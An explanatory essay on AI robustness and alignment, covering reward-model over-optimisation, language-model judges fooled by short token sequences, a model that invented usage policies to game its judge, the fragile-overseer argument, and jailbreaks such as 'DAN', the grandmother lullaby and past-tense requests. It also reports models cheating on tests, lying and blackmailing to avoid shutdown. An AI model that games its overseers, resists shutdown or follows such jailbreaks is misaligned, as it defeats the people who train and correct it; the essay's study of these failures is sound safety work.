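Some people think fragility is a minor problem if developers can give an AI the right aims. If someone tricked such a system, it would presumably try to avoid making the same mistake again. If it were capable enough to improve itself, it could find and repair its own weaknesses.

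Good aims do make an AI system safer. A misaligned system may look for chances to do harm wherever it is, while a well-meaning one does harm only if an attacker finds a weakness and gets the right input to it. A well-meaning system might also refuse permissions it doesn't need, or ask its user before doing anything serious.

These precautions work only if the system or its user detects that something is wrong. KataGo often detected a ring attack too late to save its stones. An assistant that wrongly concludes that its user has asked for a file may not check, and a user who approves dozens of routine actions a day may approve that one too. Self-repair may not keep up with attackers either. In the Go experiments, developing new attacks that beat the retrained programs took a fraction of the computation used for the retraining.

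Maria's assistant meant well, but it still put the tenants' bank details at risk because it could read a stranger's email, open the file and send messages outside the firm. Removing any one of those permissions would have stopped the theft, even if the assistant had fallen for the trick. A well-meaning but exploitable AI can therefore be safe if its permissions are narrow. If it controlled a power grid or an army, it would be only as safe as its defences against the best-equipped attacker who wanted to use it.

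### If powerful systems stay exploitable

Some of the researchers who broke KataGo have considered what would happen if nobody ever solved this problem, even for very powerful AI. They set a low standard, counting the problem as solved if attackers can't in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A system would still meet this standard if an attacker could permanently trick it into giving up 10% more in a trade.

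They find it plausible that no one will reach even this standard, because progress in machine learning tends to improve attacks as well as defences. Human-level intelligence doesn't seem to be enough, since some people give up their possessions or even their lives to cults. However, although codebreakers beat codemakers for much of history, today's best ciphers have withstood decades of attack. AI security could eventually improve in the same way, especially once a large share of the economy depends on it.

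Until then, even a well-intentioned AI would be a tempting target for hostile states, which could attack it with their own AI. If no technical defence worked, states might rely on the threat of retaliation, as nuclear powers do. They would probably still spy on each other and carry out limited sabotage, but avoid anything serious enough to provoke a major response.

The researchers also consider an agreement in which AI systems modify themselves so that they provably can't attack the other signatories. Each side would need a way to check that the others had done so. One system might instead get so far ahead that weaker rivals can't threaten it. Several countries might build such a system together, much as the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put nuclear technology under international control, but this would concentrate a dangerous amount of power. If none of these arrangements held, the systems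 might keep attacking one another. The researchers note that such a conflict could mostly transfer wealth instead of destroying it, which would make it less harmful than an ordinary war.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways, some of which the researchers acknowledge. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, and others can usually detect a missile launch and see where it came from. Many groups can carry out a cyberattack, and it is often hard to prove who was responsible. A government can't credibly threaten to retaliate against an attacker it can't identify.

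Nuclear deterrence also depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. An attack on an AI system might disable the system that would have retaliated, or turn it against its owner, which gives each side a reason to strike first. A state can parade its missiles without weakening them, but if it demonstrates an AI exploit, its rival may repair the flaw. It therefore has to make threats that others can't verify, and it may feel pressure to use an exploit before someone else discovers it. That pressure would be weaker if flaws were as hard to repair as KataGo's, but then the systems would stay vulnerable for longer.

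Narrow permissions would reduce the damage from any single attack, as they do for Maria's assistant. But a state that feared its rivals might be reluctant to accept such limits, because an AI that has to wait for approval or stick to a fixed plan could lose to one that doesn't.

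## What happens when a fragile network trains or checks another

Developers routinely train one network to raise the score that another gives it. This training can find weak spots in the scoring network without any attacker, whereas prompt injection requires an attacker who wants the agent to fail.

### How a reward model works

Developers train a reward model to predict which replies people would prefer. Labellers see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and training adjusts its weights until the scores predict the labellers' choices:

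P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. With a three-point lead, it is 95%.

The developer then trains the language model on these scores. The model writes several replies to a prompt x, the reward model scores them, and the software makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Over many rounds, this approximates

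choose the language model's weights to maximise E[r(x, y)]

where the average is over prompts x and the model's own replies y. An attack on an image classifier has the same structure. The network under attack keeps its weights, and the software searches for inputs that raise its output. If the reward model overrates certain replies, the search will tend to find them, because a reply that scores well by mistake earns as much as one that deserves its score. This can happen even if the language model has no information about the reward model.

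If longer answers were usually better in the labellers' data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Training would then push the language model towards long answers well past the point where length helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, report seeing this in other experiments at OpenAI, where models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

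### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation begins when raising a reward model's score further makes the real quality of the replies worse. Measuring real quality takes many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights, which labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

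They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights, as described above. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights alone: the model writes n replies, and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the replies had moved from those of the starting model, they used the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new replies. For best-of-n, it depends only on n:

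KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for best-of-n closely follows

R = d(α − βd)

R is zero for the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. Beyond that, the chosen replies are worse than the starting model's ordinary ones, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

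The table works this out for α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration.

| Replies to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

In this example, increasing the number of replies beyond 1,400 lowers the gold score, but losing the whole gain would take more replies than anyone could generate. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further. The gold score then follows R = d(α − β log d), with different constants, and falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Reinforcement learning also covers more distance for the same improvement, so values of d are not directly comparable between the two methods.

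Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they checked them up to n = 60,000. They found that β shrinks as the proxy gets larger. If α stays the same, halving β doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. A larger language model gained less from the training than a smaller one but did not over-optimise more, though they compared only two sizes.

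Simple noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. The expected gold score of a reply is then

proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is luck and half is real, so the gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data, on which its scores no longer track quality. Optimisation moves the language model towards such replies.

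The gold model is itself a network, so these curves measure how far one network departs from another. They don't measure the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

### Limiting the distance from the starting model

The usual precaution is to subtract a penalty for distance:

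maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL

A larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point, where the reward model is more reliable. It works like a perturbation budget that the developer sets for the search. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping training early did. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty could prevent the score from falling but not raise its peak. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

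To stop at the peak, a developer has to know where it is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far to go in an idealised case. The quality of replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, labellers have compared M pairs of replies, and a share p of all replies is relevant to any given prompt. If the KL divergence may not exceed K, the average gain in quality can't exceed

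σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is typically only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average, so K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one may cause the model to over-optimise. More data raises this limit very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

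Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of up to 4 billion. The best gold score did grow roughly in line with √(log M), although plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. They selected or reweighted replies that a model had already written, so the result still needs testing in training.

Some developers train the language model directly on the labellers' choices, without a separate reward model. Over-optimisation can still happen with no separate overseer to exploit, because the language model learns an imperfect estimate of what people want and training can push it too far in that direction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements. Correcting for the length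 of replies did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Language models as judges

Many developers now use a language model as the overseer, or judge. It reads a reply, sometimes alongside a correct answer, and gives a verdict or a score. These judges encode far more knowledge than the small proxies of 2022, but some of their mistakes are very crude.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges with ten "master keys", short inputs that contain no answer. GPT-4o accepted replies of only punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. General Verifier, a model built for grading, accepted a single blank space as correct for 66.8% of the questions in one mathematics dataset. The researchers also trained their own judges, which accepted almost none of the ten keys.

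The ten inputs are a small sample of what can fool a judge. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a search through sequences of one to seven tokens that the judge itself would be likely to write in place of the answer, and that a model in training could plausibly write too. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, these sequences made the judge accept wrong answers more than 90% of the time, compared with 54% to 72% for the earlier ten inputs.

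Models do find such inputs during training. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model came to write little more than the opening words of a solution because the judge rewarded them. The survey traces the weakness to judges that solve the question themselves instead of assessing the answer. Larger models do this more, so a more capable judge can be easier to fool.

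Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge does better when it reasons before giving a score. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold standard, trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, and then trained language models against those judges. When the judge gave a score straight away, the 2022 pattern returned, with the judge's scores rising while the gold standard's fell. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, both sets of scores rose.

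When the researchers read the replies behind this apparent success, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion weights had learned a trick. It refused the request by claiming that the request broke a usage policy, invented a policy to match, and added an assessment that called the refusal appropriate. gpt-oss-120b scored these replies highly, even though the researchers had added a rule to its instructions to guard against replies designed to win high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public test called Arena-Hard. In the creative-writing part of that test, the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models, including o4-mini.

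In the 2022 design, a falling gold score shows that the proxy has gone wrong. Here the gold standard shared the proxy's weakness, so its score did not show the problem. Testing the judges on a fixed set of replies would not have shown it either, because after training the two kinds of judge differed much less on that test than in the models they produced. Liu and colleagues also saw no benefit from a penalty on distance. But the trick was obvious to people who read the replies, and newer judges may resist it.

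Adversarial training can help overseers, as it helps image classifiers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find poor replies that a reward model scores highly and that differ from its training data. It found such replies even for Nemotron 340B, a leading reward model at the time. Adding them to a reward model's training data made later training with that reward model more stable and reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

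### The argument from fragile overseers

Gleave and McLean (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, argue that these failures threaten most plans for making powerful AI safe. Such plans usually rely on other AI systems to train or check the powerful one, and fail if the powerful system can exploit those overseers. The table gives the ratings, which they call subjective, that they assign to common methods.

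| Method | System's ability to exploit its overseer | System's incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, for example by having two systems debate in front of a judge. With both this method and reward models, the system being trained has a strong incentive to fool the overseer because it is trained to get better verdicts from it.

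Imitation learning rewards a model only for matching human examples, which leaves little to exploit but limits the model to roughly human ability. Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to get past that limit by letting an imitator consult copies of itself, then training a new model to imitate the whole group. The copies can readily find each other's weaknesses, but they have reason to avoid questions that would trigger those weaknesses. Auditing tools inspect a model without training it, so the model gets no direct reward for fooling them, though it could still have a reason to try if it expects an inspection and has long-term aims.

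Gleave and McLean worry less about fragility in the powerful system than in its overseer. A system with good aims might repair its own weaknesses, but a fragile overseer can give it bad aims. The finished system would still have those aims when no attacker is present. Keeping outsiders away during training would not help, because the overseer has to examine the system that may exploit it.

A system may not need to be very capable to exploit a fragile overseer. An attack that took little compute beat KataGo, and the Llama model in Liu and colleagues' study found a weakness in a judge about 15 times its size. Gleave and McLean put the chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world at 20%, afterwards at 45%, and never at 35%. On those odds, the first transformative systems would have an 80% chance of training under fragile overseers. These are guesses from early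 2023, but the later studies of judges give little reason to raise the 20%.

### Correcting the overseer during training

Critics of this argument point out that an overseer only has to be accurate about the replies the model is writing now, not about every possible input. People can keep it accurate by labelling new replies and retraining it often. When the model starts to exploit one of the overseer's mistakes, bad replies appear among those that people read, and the next reward model learns to score them lower. On this view, fragility makes extra labelling necessary, and larger models tend to need less of it.

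The 2022 formula gives an estimate of how much this helps. If k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, with a new reward model every time, the total gold score is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. Going from 1 round to 4 adds as much as going from 4 to 16. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed.

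Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a larger reward model in place of human labellers. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, especially when they kept all the earlier labels. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Restarting each round from the original model was reliable, but models that carried on from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so correcting a reward model doesn't necessarily undo what another model has already learned from its errors.

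*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) reports better results when the judge keeps training alongside the model. The judge learns to tell the model's answers from a collection of good reference answers, and its estimate is the model's only reward. On arithmetic, code and chemistry tasks, this worked at least as well as rewarding answers that software verified as correct. The researchers describe the judge's continued training as a key part of the method. But the method needs good reference answers, which may not exist for work beyond human ability.

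Defenders of the original argument expect difficulties in that kind of work. Today's fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities a model already has, but teaching a model new abilities might take so much training that the model finds exploits faster than people can label them. People can also be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

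The two sides also disagree about how much harm an exploited reward model would do. One side argues that a model that writes nonsense to earn reward is a bad product, so its developer has a strong incentive to fix it. The other argues that a period of mistaken rewards might strengthen some part of the model that works against its overseers, and that later corrections might train that part to avoid detection. The experiments on over-optimisation can't settle this because they measure the quality of replies.

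### Making plans that tolerate fragile overseers

Gleave and McLean are most hopeful about fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that still work when some of the networks involved are easy to exploit. One such method is to use an auditing tool only on the finished model, so that training never rewards the model for fooling the tool.

But the developer's own decisions can let the pressure back in. Companies are unlikely to abandon an expensive model because it failed one check. They will probably adjust the training and try again. Suppose a check wrongly passes a dangerous model 5% of the time, and each new version is still dangerous. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is

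1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A developer can also use several independent checks, since one working check is enough to raise the alarm. But it is hard to find checks that don't share weaknesses. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* points out that few text datasets are as large as the internet, so different language models probably learn many of the same flawed patterns. The invented usage policies fooled two different OpenAI models, and the token sequences from *AdvJudge-Zero* also worked on a reward model with 70 billion weights. A tool that examines a model's weights might share fewer weaknesses with a judge that reads the model's replies, and the model can't directly control its weights.

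When an overseer must take part in training, the developer could still undo its mistakes. After each stage, people would label the model's replies and update the reward model. The developer would then discard the newly trained model and repeat the stage from the last saved version until people approved of the result. The model that moved on to the next stage would not have been trained on the rewards people had rejected. This would take more labels and computing power, but it fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarting is safer than carrying on.

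### Whether safety needs worst-case robustness

Some researchers doubt that an AI system has to withstand the worst possible input to behave safely. People manage without that kind of robustness. Someone who suspects that reading a certain book could convince them of anything can choose not to read it. Similarly, a chatbot with many known jailbreaks usually behaves well for users who aren't trying to break it. If an AI system has good aims and understands that its judgement can fail, it has reason to avoid situations that would mislead it. On this view, a system that searches for ways around its safety measures was already unsafe.

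The opposing view is that a search for high scores acts like an adversary even when nothing in the system is hostile. Suppose an agent considers a million plans and uses a network to rate them. The network rates all but ten correctly, and no correct rating is above 10. The other ten plans are disastrous, but the network rates each of them 50. The network is right 99.999% of the time, yet an agent that takes the top-rated plan will choose a disaster every time. An agent that picks at random from the 1,000 top-rated plans will choose one only 1% of the time.

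An overseer therefore needs to be more robust when the system it rates searches harder for a high score. Developers can limit the search, but this reduces performance somewhat when the ratings are accurate.

The danger also depends on what the reward model gets wrong. Suppose a reward model for a self-driving car gives 1 point for reaching the destination and takes away 10 for a crash, but mistakenly gives 3 points for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on road signs. Training on it would produce a car that annoys its passengers, but not one that has learned to crash. If the mistake were in the penalty for crashing, the same training could produce a deadly car.

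## Whether jailbreaks show that a model has not learned good values

A fragile overseer could give a model bad aims during training. Some people think jailbreaks show that training has already gone wrong in a similar way, since a model with good values would not explain how to make nerve gas just because someone asked in Zulu. If they are right, developers have failed to teach today's models one of the simplest values, and jailbreaks should worry even people who think misuse is manageable.

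### The argument from jailbreaks

A 2026 forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, makes this argument in detail. Inner misalignment means that a model has learned a different objective from the one its developers trained it for, and the difference shows only when conditions change. Alignment by default is the view that capable models will learn human values from their training data without much special effort.

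The post sets aside borderline requests and considers only obvious ones, such as asking for a nerve agent recipe or for help hacking a hospital. The argument runs as follows:

1. The rule against helping people do obvious, serious harm is simple, and the training data is full of it.
2. Developers train models heavily on this rule and have strong commercial and legal reasons to get it right. No labeller marked a nerve agent recipe as a good answer, so the training signal pointed the right way.
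3. The model knows that people would disapprove of its answering, because it has read most of the internet.
4. The model answers anyway when someone translates the request, puts it in the past tense or hides it in a data file.
5. It must therefore have learned a narrower stand-in for the rule, which produces refusals only for requests like those in its safety training.
6. If alignment by default worked for any value, it would work for this one.

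Plenty of evidence shows that odd phrasing gets past refusals, and Wei and colleagues describe much the same failure as mismatched generalisation. The claim about heavy training is weaker than it looks, because a model can have competing objectives. Even if it had learned the rule properly, it could still break it by giving too much weight to a user's instructions.

One could also call jailbreaks a plain robustness failure, like the panda classifier's. The post rejects this because the model seems to know the rule and break it anyway, whereas the classifier simply failed to recognize the panda. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that the model has aims of its own, because a jailbroken model is doing what its user asked. Jailbreaks show that a model's refusals can be shallow, but they are at best indirect evidence of the most feared kind of inner misalignment, in which a model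 pursues its own ends unprompted.

### Whether models already grasp human values

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defended the optimistic view in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*. MikhailSamin (2023) quotes their main points to answer them in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*. Belrose and Pope argue that values can't be very complex, because almost everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. They add that language models can already judge the morality of complicated actions. In their view, an AI that learned morality before it became powerful would want to help its developers keep it moral.

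Belrose and Pope don't count jailbreaks against this view, because they regard a jailbreak as one more way for people to control an AI. The user is steering the model in a different direction from the developer. This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody can control AI, but it doesn't answer the 2026 argument, because the developer wanted a model that would keep refusing no matter what the user typed, and didn't get one. But in 2023, even their critic MikhailSamin replied that people worried about extinction were not using jailbreaks as an argument.

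Critics mainly object that a model can know what people value without caring about it. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* points out that nobody ever disputed that an AI would be able to work out what humans want. MikhailSamin expects that a capable AI with almost any aim could score well in training, and that understanding human values would make this easier. Jailbreaks fit this distinction, since a model can often explain why a recipe is dangerous and then supply it. So does the case of the OpenAI agent that wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure shortly before it helped to attack Hugging Face.

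Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, bases his optimism more on measurements. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that large language models had been good for alignment. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he admits that the next two years tested this view. Early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests and lied, and most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

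Leike reports that simple measures worked surprisingly well. Anthropic checks its models with an auditing agent, which tries to get a model to misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web. A separate language model judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned in September 2025 than Anthropic's models of that May, and Claude Opus 4.5 was better still in November. Models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Blackmail and similar behaviour fell to almost nothing after Anthropic added some example conversations, training prompts and reward-model data aimed at it.

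*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes the same trend, in which more capable models do better on several measures of alignment, including how closely they follow their developers' written specifications. But it warns that the stakes are rising faster than alignment is improving, and that nobody has fully solved adversarial robustness.

These trends are compatible with the argument from jailbreaks, since a model can behave well in nearly every audit and still fail when someone searches hard for a prompt that breaks it. The audits also rely on a language model as judge, with the weaknesses such judges have, and Leike calls the audits very imperfect. The trends are still evidence against a stronger pessimistic claim, that training can't improve a model's ordinary behaviour as it becomes more capable.

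Leike doesn't claim more than that. He says developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models do. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Evan Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic's staff, takes a similar middle position and says most current language models are pretty well aligned despite some problems.

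### What the replies explain

Readers of the 2026 post offered several other explanations of jailbreaks, each of which fits some attacks much better than others.

One explanation for jailbreaks is that a language model has no single set of values. It learned to write as many different characters, and safety training makes it usually write as one of them, the helpful and harmless assistant. In a well-known early jailbreak, users told the model that it was "DAN", an AI that could "Do Anything Now". On this account, the model stopped writing as the assistant and started writing as DAN, and the assistant's values did not change. The same could happen more gradually when an attacker fills a prompt with examples of an AI complying, or escalates their requests over a long conversation.

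This explains role-play well, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the public needs the whole system to be safe, whichever character is speaking. Alignment by default would have to give the assistant character good values and also keep the model in that character under attack. Persona jailbreaks are strong evidence that models don't reliably stay in character, but only weak evidence about the assistant's own values. Developers may be able to fix the problem of staying in character separately. In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues study ways of keeping a model in its default character.

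Another explanation is that the model has good values but was deceived, as good people can be. In the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy destroys an alien planet because adults have told him he is playing a simulation. A jailbreaker once told a model that their late grandmother used to sing the recipe for napalm as a lullaby, and asked the model to sing it again. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, so repeating it would comfort a grieving person and do no further harm. The model's mistake was to believe the story. Jailbreakers also invent circumstances in which helping would be right, which would be odd if moral reasons had no effect on the model.

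But a past-tense request for a nerve agent recipe contains no false story to believe. Critics of this reply compare the model to a person who is talked into murder without threats or lies, and whom nobody would call good but gullible. Even when there is a story, it may not fully explain why the jailbreak works. Rewording a carefully tuned jailbreak often makes it much less effective, according to one commenter on *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*. A story that deceives an otherwise good agent should still deceive it when reworded.

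The last explanation is that an input that breaks a model shows little about the model's values or safety if finding it takes an impractical amount of work, just as a cipher can be secure even though a key exists. People probably have inputs that would make them do terrible things too. Another commenter first cited Wolf and colleagues' theorem as proof that nobody can ever fix jailbreaks, then withdrew the claim that some prompt can make any behaviour almost certain. This explanation works for strings of gibberish that software finds only after thousands of attempts, but not for tricks that a teenager can try in a minute.

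| Jailbreak | Explanation that fits best | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| "DAN", fake examples of compliance, slow escalation | The model changed character | Why the assistant gives way so easily |
| Invented grandmother, false emergency | The model believed a lie | Why rewording the lie weakens it |
| Gibberish found by software | The input is costly to find | Why some strings also work on other models |
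| Rare language, past tense, data file | The model learned a shallow rule | Why it refuses so reliably in plain English |

The simple changes of form in the last row are the best evidence for the 2026 argument. None of the three replies explains them, unless the model fails to recognise a harmful request in an unusual form. That seems unlikely when it understands the request well enough to answer it.

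### How far a jailbreak should change someone's mind

Suppose someone is undecided between two views of a model. Either it has learned a shallow rule about which requests to refuse, or it has sound values but is easy to fool. Bayes' theorem says how an observation should change the odds:

odds of "shallow rule" afterwards = odds before × P(observation | shallow rule) / P(observation | sound values)

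An observation is informative only if one view makes it much more likely than the other. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each row starts again from even odds.

| Observation | Chance if the rule is shallow | Chance if the values are sound | Probability of "shallow rule" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts find some jailbreak | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| Past tense alone gets an answer | 60% | 10% | 86% |
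| A false story works, but stops working once the model learns it is false | 20% | 60% | 25% |

Learning only that experts have broken a model should therefore hardly change anyone's mind, because they would probably break it whichever view is correct. The past-tense trick is much stronger evidence. Someone who thought it 20% likely that the model had learned the shallow rule should raise that to 60% after seeing the trick work.

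Fifty past-tense jailbreaks exploit the same gap in the training, so together they are little more evidence than one. Multiplying the odds by six again for every further success would therefore be a mistake. A trick that exposes a new kind of failure, such as a request hidden in a data file, adds more evidence.

A tester could distinguish the two views by varying a jailbreak's wording and its story independently. In the grandmother example, if the model has sound values and believes the story, rewording the request should make little difference, but telling the model that the grandmother never existed should make it stop complying. If the model has learned only which phrasings to refuse, rewording should make a large difference, and telling it that the story is false should make almost none.

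The existing evidence on wording favours the shallow rule. Hughes and colleagues' random misspellings worked without giving the model any new reason to help, and the commenter's remark about rewording also supports it. But the misspellings usually took many attempts, and the remark is one person's impression, not a measurement. A model could also have learned both a shallow rule and some real moral knowledge that only weakly influences its replies.

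Such tests would have to run with the outside filters switched off. FAR.AI's good results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, are weak evidence of what the models themselves have learned, because a filter can block an answer that the model would have given. The 2026 post points out that even a complete fix would be limited evidence that alignment is easy, because success after years of repairs is different from getting the values right at the start.

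### Whether learned values would survive a hard search

Jailbreaks bear on an older dispute about how exact an AI's values need to be. Early writers on AI risk argued that human value is fragile, so that leaving out a single part could ruin everything. For example, an AI that valued happy experiences but had no equivalent of boredom might fill the universe with repetitions of the best one.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has questioned whether a small error in an AI's values would be disastrous. She points out that image generators produce realistic faces that include nostrils, although nobody gave them a list of the parts of a face. If a network can learn something that complicated from examples, it might learn human values without leaving out anything important.

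Whether an error is small depends on how one measures it. Two outcomes may be close together in a network's internal representation but very different to a person. The reverse happens when two images look the same to a person but the network labels one a panda and the other a gibbon. Optimists reply that machine learning is good at learning which things are similar, and that richer data should bring its concepts closer to ours. For example, a system that could touch objects and move around them would be harder to fool with a picture. Pessimists answer that a concept can be excellent for prediction without matching the human one, and that nobody knows how to check whether a system's concepts of values match ours. People also disagree about values far more than about what counts as a tree.

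Producing a typical example is also different from searching for an extreme one. An image generator only has to draw faces like the ones it has seen. But suppose a network is trained on a million recordings of people pressing buttons at random in a video game, none of whom gets past the first boss. If someone then asks it for a recording of a player winning the game, it will have learned almost nothing about what to produce. An AI searching for the best possible future would also be looking for something far outside its training examples, so the ability of image generators to draw realistic faces is weak evidence that the AI would choose well.

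One rough test of a classifier is to search for the picture it rates as most like a cat and see whether it looks like a cat. Ordinary networks do badly on this test, and the pictures that Salvatore and colleagues generated by raising a network's confidence mostly looked like static. The team, which includes the adversarial-robustness researcher Stanislav Fort, calls adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". They reason that if researchers can't make a network agree with people about cats across all possible pictures after a decade of work, getting an AI to behave well across all possible text and images may be harder still.

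Other work on images is more hopeful. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo used adversarial training to make classifiers more robust, then computed changes to images that would fool them. The changes had a length of up to 30, while two ordinary photographs with the same dimensions typically differ by about 130. People who saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds tended to make the same mistakes as the networks, but random changes of the same length had no effect. The networks had apparently learned boundaries between animals close to those people use, which suggests that better training can remove much of the mismatch.

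This matters to a long-running disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, and Paul Christiano, a more optimistic alignment researcher. In 2018, Yudkowsky described the difficulty of making machine learning robust as one of his two critical disagreements with Christiano. The later results for images favour Christiano somewhat, but they are hard to extend to values.

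Adversarial training works on pictures because a developer can assume that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, and so knows the correct label for every attack. The developer can't assume the same about plans, because moving one decimal point in a prescription can kill the patient. Somebody would have to judge each altered plan separately. People's judgement may also have weak spots, as the altered animal pictures show, and a network that matched it perfectly would share them.

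However, an image classifier is a poor model of a whole mind. It answers in one pass and cannot reconsider, while a person who sees something strange can look more closely or ask someone else. Fort's comparison is more worrying for an AI that acts on its first impression of a plan than for one that can notice its own uncertainty and has reason to act on it.

### Whether clearer values are easier to reverse

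Better values might create a weakness. West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that a model can't learn what is good without learning what is bad, and that the more cleanly it separates the two, the easier it may be for an attacker to swap them.

Their clearest example requires access to the model's internals. While a language model works on a prompt x, its internal state is a long list of numbers, v(x). For many kinds of behaviour, the state before one sort of answer differs from the state before another by roughly the same amount c, whatever the prompt. If c is the difference between a neutral answer about the war in Ukraine and one that favours Putin, an attacker can slant the answer by adding it:

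v⁺(x) = v(x) + c

Subtracting c pushes the answer the other way. Suppose neutral states vary around 0 along this direction with a standard deviation of 1, slanted states vary around g, and the model gives a slanted answer whenever its state is past g/2. Adding g to a neutral state then produces a slanted answer with probability Φ(g/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attack works 69% of the time if g is 1, when the two groups overlap heavily, and 99.9% of the time if g is 6. An attacker could push the poorly separated model further, but a larger push may also spoil the answer.

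An attacker who can't access the model's internals might edit its answers instead. West and Aydin found that ChatGPT refused to rewrite a neutral sentence so that it justified the attack on Ukraine, but agreed to turn a sentence that justified the attack into a neutral one. An attacker could collect many such pairs and use them to train a second model to turn neutral sentences into slanted ones. A government could then offer its citizens a foreign chatbot through its own website and quietly edit every reply.

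West and Aydin also apply the paradox to jailbreaks, citing Wolf and colleagues' evidence that safety training can make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger. Later evidence doesn't clearly fit this claim, since AISI partly credits better safety training for making biological jailbreaks harder to find. West and Aydin's article is an opinion piece that sketches possible attacks, and it does not measure whether better-aligned models are easier to reverse.

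The three attacks also differ in what they reveal about a model's values. A successful jailbreak at least shows that the model will misbehave for someone. The editing attack works even if the model never misbehaves, because another system changes its answers afterwards. The attack is better suited to spreading propaganda than to making weapons, since an editor can change the slant of an answer but can't restore a recipe that the model refused to give.

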